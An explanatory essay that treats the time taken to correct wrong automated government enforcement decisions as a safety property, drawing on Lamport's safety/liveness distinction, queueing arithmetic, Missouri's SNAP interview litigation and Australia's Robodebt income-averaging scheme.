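# Redress Latency as a Safety Property of AI Systems Used in Government Enforcement

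## What is redress latency, and why treat it as a safety property?

Redress latency is the time from a wrong enforcement action by a government to its full correction for the person affected. It matters most when enforcement is automated. Tax offices, benefit agencies and traffic authorities use programs to raise debts, stop payments, issue fines and select people for investigation, often without an official reviewing each case. These programs take seconds, but correcting a mistake takes letters, phone calls, a review and perhaps a hearing, and the person may have to keep paying throughout.

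### One debt, 610 days

In an invented case, Ines works part-time in a bakery and draws a small benefit to top up her wages. On day 0 she receives a letter saying that she owes $4,200 plus a penalty of $630, because a program compared her benefit claims with tax records and flagged her income as under-reported. The program is wrong because her employer appears in the tax data under two spellings of its name, and it counted the same wages twice.

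It takes Ines until day 20 to find her old payslips and ask the agency to look again. An officer reruns the calculation, gets the same answer and confirms the debt on day 95. By then the agency is already taking money out of her wages, and it also keeps her tax refund. She appeals to a tribunal on day 118. On day 402 the tribunal notices the two spellings and cancels the debt. She gets her money back on day 447. The penalty is in a different ledger, so clearing it takes another phone call and 43 more days. Meanwhile, a debt collector has reported her to a credit bureau, which deletes the entry on day 610.

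The agency's statistics would show a 75-day review, and the tribunal's would show a 284-day appeal, for a total of 359 days. Ines's redress latency is 610 days. The other 251 days fall before, between and after the official procedures, and most of them come after she has won.

In real cases, the harm lasts longer. *Robogovt* (Ng, 2025) describes the system Michigan used to detect unemployment-benefit fraud, which wrongly flagged more than 40,000 residents between 2013 and 2015. The state seized their tax refunds, garnished their wages and charged penalties of four times what they supposedly owed, plus interest. About 1,100 people filed for bankruptcy, and the damage to credit records lasted seven years, during which people could not get jobs or rent homes. A refund cannot repair all of this, so "full correction" in practice has to mean restoring everything the state still can.

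The 610 days are Ines's individual latency, the figure for one person's case. Systemic latency is the time from the first wrong decision a defect causes until the agency removes the defect or stops the system. Suppose the program began double-counting employers 300 days before Ines got her letter, and the agency's programmers fix it on day 900. Systemic latency is then 1,200 days. Ines's victory on day 402 didn't fix the defect, so other people could still get wrong letters until day 900.

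Stopping a harmful system and giving redress to the people it harmed can happen at different times, and either can come first. In Michigan the agency agreed in 2017 to stop using the system's automated functions without human review, but the state's supreme court did not rule until 2022 that people could sue state agencies for damages over violations of their constitutional rights. In Australia the Robodebt scheme, which by Ng's count inflated the debts of more than 600,000 people, kept running while individuals won their appeals.

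A successful appeal doesn't necessarily fix the system that made the decision. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues that when one of thousands of human officials has an odd bias, reversing a single decision barely improves the whole system and probably doesn't change how that official decides the next case. Fixing shared software should do more, because the repair applies to every later case. But someone has to tell the people who maintain the program about the ruling, and an appeal that settles one person's debt may not require anyone to do so. Outsiders who try to find the defect themselves also face delays. According to Legal Action Group's *Automated decision making risks to fairness*, the Public Law Project, a British legal charity, found while investigating a government triage tool that getting information about such a tool can take years, and that the next software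 update can make the information obsolete. Even after an agency finds the defect, the old decisions still need to be corrected. Bulk correction does this for everyone affected, without waiting for each person to appeal.

### The systems and the ladder of review

Automated enforcement here means government action that imposes a debt, penalty, suspension or investigation based wholly or largely on a computer's output. The simplest systems apply a fixed rule to a measurement, as a speed camera does. Data matching compares records that different bodies keep for different purposes and treats a mismatch as a sign of wrongdoing. Ines's letter and Michigan's fraud findings both came from data matching. Ng reports that Michigan's system took any discrepancy as evidence of illegal conduct and entered a default finding against the person. Machine-learned risk scores use a model fitted to past cases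 to estimate how likely someone is to have been overpaid or to have lied, and an agency can use the scores to choose whom to investigate.

*Decision Time* (Susser, 2022), a paper on the speed of automated decisions, distinguishes detecting an infringement from making an assessment. Detection usually answers a yes-or-no question about a single moment, such as whether a car was over the speed limit. An assessment places a person on a scale, using evidence from months or years. Data matching doesn't fit neatly into either category, because a year of irregular earnings requires an assessment but the program treats it as a yes-or-no detection.

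Any of these systems can produce a false positive, wrongly marking someone as owing money, ineligible or offending. The cause may be a badly calibrated camera, a misspelt employer or a score that is accurate on average but wrong about a particular person. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) points out that a machine-learning model's errors sometimes originate outside its internal logic. Rerunning the calculation, as Ines's reviewing officer did, can therefore reproduce a mistake and appear to confirm it.

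A person who disputes a decision usually goes through several levels of review. The first is internal review, in which the agency reconsiders its own decision. The next is merits review, typically by a tribunal, which can decide the case afresh on the facts and replace the agency's decision with its own. The level above that is judicial review, in which courts mostly consider whether the agency acted lawfully and often send the case back rather than decide it. Separately, an ombudsman investigates complaints but in many places can only recommend a remedy. The reversal rate is the share of decided appeals in which the original decision changes.

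How an appeal goes depends heavily on the burden of proof, the rule that determines who loses if nobody can establish a disputed fact. Had Ines thrown her payslips away, the tribunal might have had no way to tell whether she earned the money once or twice. She would then have owed the debt only if the burden was on her. While an appeal is pending, enforcement stops only if the appeal has suspensive effect. Hers did not, so the deductions continued.

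"Redress latency" is a descriptive label with no settled legal meaning, and a high figure does not by itself put an agency in breach of any obligation. Legal texts refer instead to a "reasonable" time. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on keeping institutional queues within bounds, notes that the rights to a fair hearing within a reasonable time and to good administration cover courts and, in the European Union, administrative bodies too. It argues that an endless queue would breach these rights, and that an explicit cap lets an institution state a time and be accountable for it.

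Writing on AI and redress has also been vague about time. *Toward Empowering AI Governance with Redress Mechanisms* sets aside the differences between redress and related terms such as remedy, recourse and contestability. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* defines contestability as the ability to alter a past decision, but a change made three years late would still meet that definition. Some recent proposals do include time limits. *The urban right to AI* (2026) proposes "time-bounded" recourse, in tiers that range from correcting a document to a review that can shut a system down, and *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) calls for a second look on defined timelines. Computer science offers a more precise way to describe what such time limits add.

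### "Eventually" and "within T days"

In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (1977) wanted a practical way to prove that programs with several processes running at once behave correctly. He distinguished two kinds of claim that need different proofs. A safety property states that something will not happen, for example that a process never puts a message into a full buffer. A liveness property states that something must happen, for example that the program finishes. "Safety" is a technical term here and doesn't imply that anything is harmless. In his note on the paper, Lamport says he took both names from Petri nets, an older way of modelling processes, where their formal meanings are quite different.

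Traffic lights show the difference. If both roads at a crossing get a green light, the breach happens at a definite moment and a photograph can prove it. Surfing Complexity's *A liveness example in TLA+* (2024) observes that when a light stays red, the driver can't tell whether it is slow or broken.

In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) formally represent one run of a system as an infinite sequence of states, $\sigma = s_0 s_1 s_2 \ldots$, and a property $P$ as the set of acceptable runs.

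- $P$ is a safety property if every run outside $P$ has a finite opening stretch that already settles the matter, so that no continuation can bring the run back into $P$.
- $P$ is a liveness property if no finite opening stretch ever settles the matter against it, because some continuation always leads into $P$.

Suppose the state of an enforcement system now includes today's date and every wrong action so far. Each wrong action $e$ happens on day $t_e$ and is fully corrected on day $c_e$. The promise "every error is eventually corrected" means that $c_e$ is finite for every $e$. However many errors are outstanding on a given day, the agency could still correct them all the next day, so a record that ends on that day cannot show a breach. This makes the promise a liveness property, of the type Alpern and Schneider call "leads-to", in which every event of one sort is eventually followed by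 an event of another sort. On day 609 the agency has not broken its promise to Ines, and it would not have broken it on day 6,090 either.

The promise "every error is corrected within $T$ days" means that $c_e - t_e \le T$ for every error $e$. Suppose $T$ is 90. If Ines's debt still stands after day 90, nothing the agency does later can make the promise true. A finite record is enough to prove that the promise was broken, when, and for whom, so the promise is a safety property.

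Real-time requirements fit the usual classification of safety and liveness badly, because a deadline only expires if the clock keeps moving. In *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, Henzinger (1992) therefore defined safety and liveness relative to a condition such as the progress of time. Under that definition, a bounded response ("something good" within a certain time) behaves much like a safety property. Lamport (2025), in *A Science of Concurrent Programs*, says that requiring something within a fixed time is a safety property, but also describes runs in which the clock advances by ever smaller steps and never reaches the deadline. Physical clocks don't do this, but an administrative clock can fail to reach its deadline if the agency may suspend the count whenever it asks for another document. Day 90 might then never arrive, and the agency would again be required only to respond "eventually".

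Averages are also weak guarantees. Mazzocchi (2023), in conference slides that extend the theory from yes-or-no properties to quantities, lists average response time as an example of liveness. Enough quick cases later can always bring down a poor long-run average. An agency can be held to its average for a single completed year, but nobody can tell from a missed target whose case went wrong, and the agency can meet the target while a few people wait a decade.

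A safety property is useful in practice because someone can watch for a breach and act on it. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) applies the same distinction to present-day AI agents. Where nobody can prove in advance that an agent will behave, it proposes monitors that observe the agent as it runs and intervene when a violation is imminent. It also recommends putting important limits in a small trusted mechanism outside the agent. The administrative equivalent is a stop rule, a threshold set in advance at which the government agency must pause an automated system. An agency can apply the rule "pause if any proven error is older than 90 days", but not "pause if errors are not eventually corrected", because on any given day the errors might still be corrected later.

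Classifying a limit on redress latency as a safety property does not determine how large $T$ should be. A limit of 10,000 days meets the formal definition as well as a limit of ten. Errors are also not immediately apparent. On day 90 only Ines believes that her debt is wrong, and the breach can't be proved until the tribunal rules on day 402. From day to day, an agency can monitor only a proxy, such as the age of every disputed debt, which leaves out people who never dispute their debts.

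The wording of the promise also matters. Lamport warns that a program that does nothing satisfies most safety properties. Similarly, an agency that rejects every review request within a week will meet any deadline for *deciding* reviews, so the deadline has to apply to corrections. A promise to correct errors "eventually" still has some use. Lamport grants that such a promise is worthless in theory, since a program that is bound to finish may take a billion years, but a program that never finishes certainly won't finish soon enough. By the same reasoning, an agency that can't explain how it would remove a false debt from its books shouldn't promise to do so within 90 days.

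### Speed as a moral matter

The formal theory doesn't explain why the delay matters. Susser comes closer in *Decision Time*, arguing that how long a judgment takes, when it comes and how often it recurs all affect accuracy, fairness and accountability, so the speed of automated decisions is not a neutral gain in efficiency. Susser also considers "lived time", the experience of the person being judged, who needs time to understand a decision before being able to accept or resist it.

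Susser's most relevant concept is displacement. If decisions are open to review, making them faster can simply shift the burden of dealing with errors to the appeals process. This happened to social media companies when they automated content moderation. The programs made many mistakes, users demanded a right to contest them, and the companies had to build slow and expensive appeal systems. The process still looked efficient when judged only by the initial decisions.

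In government enforcement, much of the displaced burden falls on the person, who spends hours on hold and goes without the money. Susser's paper is about the speed of deciding, and extending its argument to the speed of correcting is a short further step. An agency whose system takes a second to raise a debt and 610 days to undo it values its own time very differently from the citizen's. Susser, drawing on the political theorist Elizabeth Cohen, treats that kind of difference as a judgment about people's worth.

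Speed is not bad in itself, as Susser acknowledges. Faster decisions help citizens who are waiting for them, and Sales, a UK Supreme Court judge, counts them among the benefits of automation. Societies also set time norms deliberately. Americans accused of a crime have a right to a speedy trial, and Susser notes that this limit applies even if it means leaving out relevant information. This is a precedent for setting a legal deadline and accepting some loss of accuracy to meet it.

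### Is latency only a service standard?

A lawyer or senior official may still object that this gets the priorities wrong. A debt with no legal basis is unlawful from day 1, and a prompt refund doesn't make it lawful. Quick correction helps only people who complain, while getting decisions right the first time helps everyone. On this view, latency is a measure of service quality, like call-waiting time, that a decent agency reports and tries to improve. Time targets can also do damage. Susser retells Virginia Eubanks's account of Indiana's automated welfare enrolment, where the contract measured call centres on response time and not on the accuracy of their determinations, and workers had an incentive to close cases early.

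The Indiana example is a serious one, but its clock rewarded fast handling, so it would have recorded a hasty, mistaken refusal as a success. A clock that stops only when the error is fully corrected would have kept running after that refusal.

No system is free of error. A program that is 99 percent accurate and sends out 500,000 notices still wrongs 5,000 people. The harm grows with the number of people wronged, which depends on accuracy, and with how long each of them stays wronged, which depends on latency. Latency also matters when the whole scheme is unlawful, because the scheme keeps collecting money until someone with the power to stop it does.

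Sometimes the delay itself is the legal defect. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) studies *Holmes v. Knodell*, a Missouri case in which food-assistance applicants faced long waits and could not reach a live person for an interview. There was no single faulty rule to strike out. The judge could order the state to ensure the opportunity to interview, but it remained unclear how the state would do it. In another food-assistance case, by contrast, an automated match had added an unlawful eligibility condition, and the fix was to remove the match. The paper concludes that fairness, accuracy and timeliness are all "properties of system performance", which puts timeliness on a level with accuracy.

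Part of the objection still holds. An agency could correct every proven error within 30 days and still send letters it knows to be unreliable, displacing the work of finding mistakes onto the recipients. A limit on latency alone would not prevent this, so it must be combined with requirements for a lawful basis and a tolerable error rate.

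## How does a slow appeal multiply an automated error?

A faulty program keeps making the same mistake until someone fixes the program. The number of people living with an uncorrected mistake therefore depends on both how often the program errs and how quickly the agency corrects past mistakes.

### Errors per week times weeks to correct

Suppose a program sends out 10,000 debt notices a week and 5 percent of them, or 500, are wrong. If each error takes four weeks to correct, 2,000 people are waiting on any given day, because everyone who was sent a wrong notice in the past four weeks is still waiting. If correction takes 52 weeks, 26,000 people are waiting, even though the program is just as accurate.

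This is an instance of Little's law, which the operations researcher John Little proved in 1961:

$$L = \lambda W$$

Here $L$ is the average number of people in a system, $\lambda$ is the average rate at which they enter, and $W$ is the average time they stay. The law holds as long as these averages converge in the long run, even if some people wait longer than others or leave in a different order than they came.

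Here $W$ has to be the whole redress latency. If all 500 people affected each week waited 610 days, as Ines did, to have their debts undone, about 43,600 people would be waiting at any time. An agency that used the 359 days in the official statistics would estimate about 25,600.

Long latency is also hard to notice early. After four weeks, the fast and slow agencies both have 2,000 uncorrected errors. The fast one stays at that level, while the slow one adds 500 a week for another 48 weeks. A three-month pilot of the slow system would end with 6,500 people waiting, a quarter of the eventual number.

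Systemic latency determines how many people the defect harms. A defect that lasts $D$ weeks wrongs $500D$ people, which is 26,000 in one year and 78,000 in three. If each of them waits $W$ weeks for correction, the total burden is $500 \times D \times W$ person-weeks. For a defect that lasts a year, the burden is 104,000 person-weeks if corrections take four weeks and 1,352,000 if they take 52.

The two latencies are often linked, because the agency may learn about the defect from a successful appeal. Suppose it repairs the program on the day it corrects the first error, so that $D = W$. With four-week corrections, the agency wrongs 2,000 people for four weeks each, or 8,000 person-weeks. With 52-week corrections, it wrongs 26,000 people for a year each, or 1,352,000 person-weeks. Corrections that take 13 times as long lead to 169 times the burden. The burden is larger still if the agency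 does not repair the program after its first lost appeal.

### When appeals arrive faster than decisions

So far $W$ has been chosen in advance, but in practice it depends on the queue of appeals, which depends on how many the reviewers can decide.

Suppose 600 people appeal every week. Half of them are among the 500 who received wrong notices, and the other half are disputing correct notices. The reviewers can decide 500 appeals a week, so the backlog grows by 100 a week and reaches 5,200 after a year. Someone who appeals at that point has 10.4 weeks of cases ahead of them. After two years the backlog is 10,400 and the wait is 20.8 weeks. Both keep growing as long as appeals outnumber decisions, so there is no long-run average wait to use in Little's law.

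While the backlog is growing, statistics on decided appeals understate how long new appeals will take. If the reviewers take cases in order, an appeal they decide at the end of the first year arrived in week 43 and waited 8.7 weeks. The agency can truthfully report that wait, but a person who files an appeal at that point will wait 10.4 weeks.

Matching capacity to demand only stops the backlog from growing. If the agency raises its capacity to 600 decisions a week after the first year, the 5,200 cases remain and each new appellant waits 8.7 weeks. Clearing the backlog within another year takes 700 decisions a week, which is 40 percent more than the original capacity, even though demand exceeded that capacity by 20 percent.

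Automation makes it easy for an agency to send more notices than its reviewers can handle on appeal. The agency can double the number of notices by changing a setting in the program, but to review more appeals it has to recruit and train more people.

### Why harm can grow faster than time

Counting person-weeks gives the fortieth week of a false debt the same weight as the first. Some harms accumulate at a roughly steady rate. In *Holmes v. Knodell* (2024), the US District Court for the Western District of Missouri observed that people were deprived of nutrition every day they went without food assistance. Other harms accumulate faster over time or occur all at once when the person crosses some threshold.

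Interest is the simplest case, because it raises the supposed debt while the person waits. A long wait can also push the person into bankruptcy, which a refund alone doesn't undo. Credit damage similarly depends on timing, because a correction that comes just after a lender hears about the debt may be too late to keep the person's record clean.

Michigan's false fraud findings led to all of these losses, but it is much less certain how many would have been prevented by faster correction. The state's heavy penalties could have ruined some people even if it had heard their appeals quickly. The evidence for lost housing is weaker still, because the harm in Michigan was being unable to rent a new home, which is different from losing a current one.

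Missed deadlines are more clearly connected to delay. The Missouri case concerned the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the federal food benefit that US states administer. Applicants had to complete an interview, and the state's computer automatically refused anyone who hadn't done so within 30 days, no matter how often they had tried to call. The state didn't pause the deadline while it considered a disabled applicant's request for help, so an applicant still waiting for an answer when the 30 days ran out was refused and had to apply again. An appeal deadline can have the same effect if it runs while someone waits for the agency to explain its decision or send the file.

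Waiting can be harmful even without a financial loss. In *Is This Not Enough?*, Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) compared applicants' discussions on Reddit with the official impact assessment of Canada's visa triage system, which converts answers to a largely fixed questionnaire into an impact level from I to IV. They concluded that waiting had serious consequences for applicants that the assessment didn't adequately capture. The study covers visa applications rather than appeals, and people who post about their visas are probably not typical applicants. It gives a reason to count waiting as a harm, but no way to calculate how that harm grows over time.

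### Half the errors or half the delay?

In the basic model, halving the error rate is as good as halving the correction time, because either one cuts the number of people waiting from 26,000 to 13,000. But halving the error rate also spares 250 people a week from ever receiving a wrong notice. With faster correction alone, all 500 still receive one, though they get it corrected sooner.

Which is better overall depends on how harm grows. Let $h(W)$ be the harm to one person whose correction takes $W$ weeks. Halving the error rate always halves the total harm. Halving the delay does better than that only if

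$$h(W/2) < \tfrac{1}{2}\,h(W).$$

Suppose a wrong notice costs someone $100 in time and trouble at once and another $10 every week until it is corrected. The harm is $620 if correction takes 52 weeks and $360 if it takes 26, so halving the delay removes 42 percent of the harm. Suppose the person also loses their home in week 30, at a cost of $2,000. Halving the delay now prevents the eviction and reduces the harm from $2,620 to $360, or by 86 percent. If the eviction came in week 20, halving the delay would reduce the harm by only about 10 percent. The time limit on appeals should therefore be short enough that errors are corrected before the worst consequences occur.

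Reducing errors also shortens the queue. In the overloaded example, halving the error rate removes 150 of the 600 weekly appeals, if wronged people still appeal at the same rate. Reviewers can decide 500 appeals a week, so with only 450 arriving, the backlog begins to shrink. Hiring reviewers does not reduce the error rate unless someone uses their rulings to repair the program.

Improving accuracy therefore looks like the better investment when an agency knows what is causing its errors. Often it doesn't know, but it can still correct errors faster.

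The model's largest omission is the people who never appeal, who make up 200 of the 500 people wronged each week in the example. The errors against them remain until someone else finds them, which takes an audit rather than a faster tribunal. Suppose the agency hires enough reviewers to correct every appealed error in four weeks. After a year, 1,200 wronged people are waiting for their appeals, and another 10,400 have never appealed. About nine in ten uncorrected errors therefore never reach the appeals system, and the number of these errors grows by 200 a week.

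The calculation also assumes that every wronged person who appeals succeeds. When a reviewer wrongly confirms a false debt, the wronged person joins the permanent total, even though the case counts as closed in the statistics. People who give up partway through an appeal also add to that total, and their number may depend on the wait. Missouri's records show in some detail what happens when people in urgent need face an overloaded queue.

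### Missouri's interview line

*Holmes v. Knodell* concerned access to a benefit interview, not an appeal against a decision. Missouri had federal permission not to schedule SNAP interviews in advance. The state sent applicants a letter telling them to phone a call centre, and also tried to call them. Most applicants got only one call. Anyone who answered but said they didn't have time for the interview never got another automatic call about that application.

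The phone system turned callers away. When the queue exceeded a set length, the software estimated the caller's wait and added two hours. If that total ran past closing time, it played a recorded message and ended the call, which the state called a "deflection". During the first half of 2023, the centre was open until 6 p.m. but routinely began deflecting calls by 2 p.m. The interview line deflected 64,053 calls in July 2023, and callers who got into the queue waited more than 50 minutes on average to speak to someone. That month, more than half of all SNAP denials were for missing the interview. These are called procedural denials because they don't depend on whether the person qualifies.

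Denise Davis, one of the plaintiffs, applied three times. The call centre could find no record of her first application. After the second, she spent two weeks in hospital with kidney failure and then called repeatedly, sometimes with more than 700 people ahead of her. On some calls, the system cut her off after she had held for two or three hours and fewer than 100 people were ahead. The state refused the application. She tried about fifteen more times after her third application, but got an interview and her benefits only after joining the lawsuit. The state did not dispute that she was eligible.

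Here the delay caused wrong decisions as well as prolonging them. People the state refused for missing an interview had to reapply, which required another interview and put them back in the same queue. Another applicant, Patricia Matousek, applied three times, and the state refused her each time for the same reason.

The state could act quickly when it had to. At the court's suggestion, the plaintiffs' lawyers began telling the state's lawyers about applicants who couldn't get an interview, and the state promptly arranged one for each. Just over three dozen people benefited. Speeding up cases for people with lawyers reduces their individual latency but does almost nothing about systemic latency.

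The district court ruled in May 2024 that Missouri was violating federal food-assistance law, disability law and the constitutional right to due process. A year later, in its remedies order in *Holmes v. Bax* (2025), as the case was renamed after a change of director, the court found "no progress". In March 2025 the average wait on the interview line was almost 50 minutes and the longest was more than six hours. The line deflected 50,488 calls, and another 15,896 callers hung up. According to the order, the state had rejected 48.22 percent of SNAP applications solely because the applicant hadn't completed an interview.

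The court set targets for 90 percent of callers to wait no more than 20 minutes and for rejections for missed interviews to fall to at most 20 percent of applications. It also prohibited the state from refusing people for a missed interview if they had made reasonable attempts to get one, for example if the system had deflected them more than once or kept them on hold for more than 15 minutes on two occasions. This rule prevents eligible people from being refused because of the queue, the point at which harm rises sharply, although it doesn't shorten the queue itself. An agency can introduce it without waiting for new staff.

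Missouri appealed. *SNAP Advocates Defend Victories in Lawsuit Over Missouri SNAP Dysfunction* (2025), a statement from the plaintiffs' lawyers at the National Center for Law and Economic Justice (NCLEJ), attributes 37 percent of denials in September 2025 to missed interviews. That figure is not directly comparable with the 48.22 percent in the court's order, which the order describes as a share of applications. The state's lawyer argued that the plaintiffs had no right to sue because all three individuals had received their benefits, according to NCLEJ's *Missouri resists SNAP reforms at Eighth Circuit*. One of the judges asked whether the system's problems could still burden them when they had to renew. The district court had rejected a similar argument in 2024, reasoning that one interview didn't repair the system. If courts generally accepted the state's argument, an agency could protect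 a defective system by quickly correcting the case of anyone who sued.

The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, filed its opinion in *Holmes v. Bax* on August 19, 2026. The waiting times and denial rates here come from the trial record and the state's monthly reports, and they are informative about queues regardless of the legal outcome.

### A queue that creates its own callers

In *Due Process on Hold*, Daw, Pache and Zhou use the Missouri records to model what happens when people who hang up call again. Their data include daily reports from four call centres between September 2021 and December 2023. The average abandonment rate, weighted by the number of calls, was 54.5 percent. The court's figure of 32 percent covered only the interview queue, while some of the centres in the study also handled other programmes, such as Medicaid.

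In the model, new applicants join the queue at a rate of $\lambda$ per day. Callers who lose patience give up for good, call back within hours or call back days later. Those who reach staff may complete the interview, or they may need to find a document and call again. Successful applicants receive benefits but have to call for another interview after about six months to renew them. In a standard call-centre model, by contrast, people leave permanently when they hang up or finish a call.

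Daw, Pache and Zhou then replace individual callers with a continuous flow, as if they were water moving between tanks. This "fluid" approximation ignores random variation, which matters less in a large call centre, and gives simple formulas for a queue that is persistently overloaded. If $c$ staff each complete $\mu_+$ successful interviews a day, the number of people who give up for good each day is

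$$\text{lost} = \lambda - r\,c\,\mu_+$$

where $r$ is the probability that a successful applicant leaves the programme before having to renew. The factor $r$ is there because renewals use up interviews. If a typical recipient goes through four successful interviews before leaving, the centre can take on only one new person for every four interviews it completes. Everyone else who applies must eventually drop out.

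This formula doesn't include people's persistence. For a given number of new applicants and a given capacity, more redialling produces more calls and a longer queue, which makes the centre look busier, but the same number of people lose out. In one of the paper's illustrations, 40 percent of hang-ups are final, so there are 2.5 abandoned calls for each person who gives up. If only 10 percent were final, there would be ten.

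The data don't identify repeat callers, so the researchers inferred the number of new ones. At one congested centre, their best fit was that 623 of about 2,930 daily calls came from new applicants, or roughly one in five. The rest were redials, follow-ups and renewals. This estimate is rough, because the researchers assumed the typical time before a quick redial and tried a range of values for how often people give up. At that centre, the model's estimates of the time to reach a member of staff differed from the observed 118 minutes by 27 minutes on average.

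Redialling also affects how many staff a centre needs. The Erlang-A formula is the standard tool for staffing centres with impatient callers. Federal guidance on SNAP call centres mentions it but acknowledges that social services may not fit its assumptions. Erlang-A assumes that callers who hang up never call back, so abandoned calls shorten the queue. But people who need food and have nowhere else to apply often call again later. The table shows how many staff are needed to bring the average wait below one minute, according to *Due Process on Hold*.

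| Call centre | Actual staff | Actual average wait (minutes) | Staff needed, redial model | Staff needed, Erlang-A |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 32.5 | 4.4 | 52 | 13 |
| 2 | 52 | 38.8 | 194 | 125 |
| 3 | 72 | 45.5 | 217 | 203 |
| 4 | 51 | 1.8 | 58 | 58 |

Erlang-A's shortfall ranges from nothing at centre 4 to 75 percent at centre 1. With a different target, keeping abandoned calls below 10 percent, the shortfall at centre 1 reaches 85 percent. That figure deserves little weight because a model of an overloaded queue fits centre 1 poorly. The centre received 228 calls a day lasting about 21 minutes each, which is a day's work for nine people, and it had more than 30. Its short waits probably have some other cause, such as staff being assigned to other tasks. At the two badly congested centres, the shortfall was between 6.5 and 38.5 percent across both targets. Even 6.5 percent matters,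 because a queue that is slightly short of capacity keeps generating calls.

Missouri thought it needed at least 150 more staff to reduce waits to under two minutes. The paper's model estimates that the state could get the same result with no extra staff by cutting the time per call by 75 percent, or by extending the renewal period from six months to a year. With 50 extra staff, a 50 percent cut in call time would be enough. These estimates are based on centre 2, where calls averaged about 22 minutes, so a 75 percent cut would leave five and a half. That seems very short for an interview that the state told callers in its phone menu would take 20 to 30 minutes. Adding 50 staff and halving call time is easier to imagine, though it still requires 11-minute calls.

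Longer renewal periods reduce the number of interviews without rushing anyone, but they may require a change in federal policy. In the model, they reduce dropouts more than they shorten the average wait. More staff and faster calls have the same proportional effect in the model, but only if the faster calls succeed as often. If a hurried interviewer forgets to ask for a document, the applicant has to call again.

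### From interviews to appeals

A written appeal keeps its place in the queue without further action, whereas a caller who hangs up loses theirs. *Due Process on Hold* draws a similar contrast between court cases, which can stay open for long periods, and SNAP interviews, which must happen within 30 days. The simple backlog of 600 appeals and 500 decisions therefore models a tribunal better than the redial model does, and Missouri's staffing shortfalls should not be used as estimates for tribunals.

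The redial model is more relevant to the stages before and around an appeal. People may have to phone to find out why they owe money, ask for a review or stop a deduction from their wages. If they can't get through, they are likely to try again. Someone with a pending appeal may also call for an update or send the same documents twice. If the reviewers handle those contacts themselves, a longer wait reduces the number of appeals they can decide. In the earlier example, if answering queries took the time of one decision a week for every 100 cases in the backlog, the 5,200 cases waiting after a year would reduce output by 52 decisions a week, and the backlog would grow by 152 a week instead of 100. Missouri's data can't show how large this effect is in any appeals system, but an agency could measure it by counting the contacts per open case.

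People abandon appeals as they do other queues, so a shrinking backlog is ambiguous. If pending appeals fall from 5,200 to 3,000, reviewers may have decided the other 2,200 cases, or those 2,200 people may have withdrawn, missed a hearing or stopped answering letters. A planner who relied on Erlang-A's assumption would count these departures as relief for the queue, but anyone who left with a false debt would still have it.

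## Why did Australia's Robodebt scheme continue while people were winning appeals?

A successful appeal shortens systemic latency only if the agency uses the ruling to fix its system. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, officials used a flawed calculation to raise debts against benefit recipients. Starting in 2016, the appeals tribunal rejected that calculation hundreds of times. Officials corrected the debts of people who had appealed but kept using the calculation on everyone else until November 2019.

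The fullest account is the *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023). The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, heard 115 witnesses, many of them from the Department of Human Services and the Department of Social Services. Human Services ran the scheme through Centrelink, its benefits agency, while Social Services was responsible for benefits policy and law.

### Averaging a casual worker's pay

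Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, so that someone who has no work for two weeks gets help in those two weeks. But employers gave the tax office a total for the year or part of it. Under Robodebt, a program divided this total by the number of fortnights it covered and assumed the person had earned the same amount in each one.

Suppose a casual worker named Tom earns $1,200 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half. The benefit, simplified here, is $600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. Tom claims it only for the 13 fortnights when he has no work and correctly receives $7,800.

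Tom's employer reports paying him $15,600 for the year. The program spreads this evenly over 26 fortnights, at $600 each. At that income, Tom would have been entitled to only $350 in each fortnight he claimed, so the program calculates an overpayment of $250 a fortnight, or $3,250 in total. A 10 percent penalty, which the real scheme also charged, brings the debt to $3,575, although Tom owes nothing.

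The calculation would have been right if Tom had earned a steady $600 all year, but Carney (2026), in *Australian Social Services Scandals*, cites departmental data showing that fewer than one in ten people on benefits had such regular pay. In an article for Austaxpolicy, the social-policy researcher Peter Whiteford writes that averaging works especially badly for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

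Human Services had evidence before the scheme began that averaging produced inaccurate debts. In 2014 it compared averaged debts with manual calculations, and just over 95 percent differed, according to a summary of the Commission's report released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Some of the people in that 95 percent did owe money, but a different amount.

### From pilot to closure

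For years before Robodebt, Human Services had compared its records with tax data and treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate. Compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, contacted the recipients and, if necessary, asked employers for exact pay records. Robodebt removed most of this work. According to the Commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the original plan covered 866,857 mismatches from three past financial years. The government expected the budget package that included Robodebt to save $1.7 billion over five years.

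In late 2014, lawyers at Social Services advised that debts based on averaging might not be consistent with the law. The briefing that Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services, signed in February 2015 mentioned that legislation would have to change. When the proposal reached Cabinet's budget committee a month later, it no longer referred to averaging, and it included an assurance that the method of assessing income would stay the same. The Commission found that the proposal was apt to mislead Cabinet.

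Human Services ran a pilot with 2,600 people in May and June 2015. About 60 percent did not respond, far more than assumed in the budget. A manual version of the scheme, in which staff applied the averages, nevertheless started on 1 July. The online version followed in July 2016, and by September the department was sending 20,000 notices a week, as many as the cases it had previously investigated in a year. By 27 January 2017 it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 percent of those who had gone through the online system.

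By then, newspapers were reporting many demonstrably false debts. Human Services renamed the system in February 2017 and added a manual step before averaging. It also paused income averaging until August for people who had received a first letter but had not started or finished their review. It then resumed, and over the next three financial years used averaging in roughly 52 to 66 percent of its debt calculations. On 19 November 2019 the government announced that it would no longer raise debts solely from averaged tax data, and it closed the scheme on 30 June 2020.

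Carney counts 794,000 unfounded debts against 526,000 people, while Ng puts the number of people at more than 600,000. The government later had to refund or cancel the debts. The budgeted savings were $4.8 billion, but the Commission estimated that the scheme saved $406 million and cost $971 million, a net loss of about $565 million.

### Why so few people appealed

The Department of Human Services expected recipients to disprove the tax data, sometimes for work they had done five years earlier. On its website, the department had advised people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had gone out of business, and some recipients didn't want a former boss to know they had been on benefits. The department also left the compliance team's phone number off its letters so that people would respond online.

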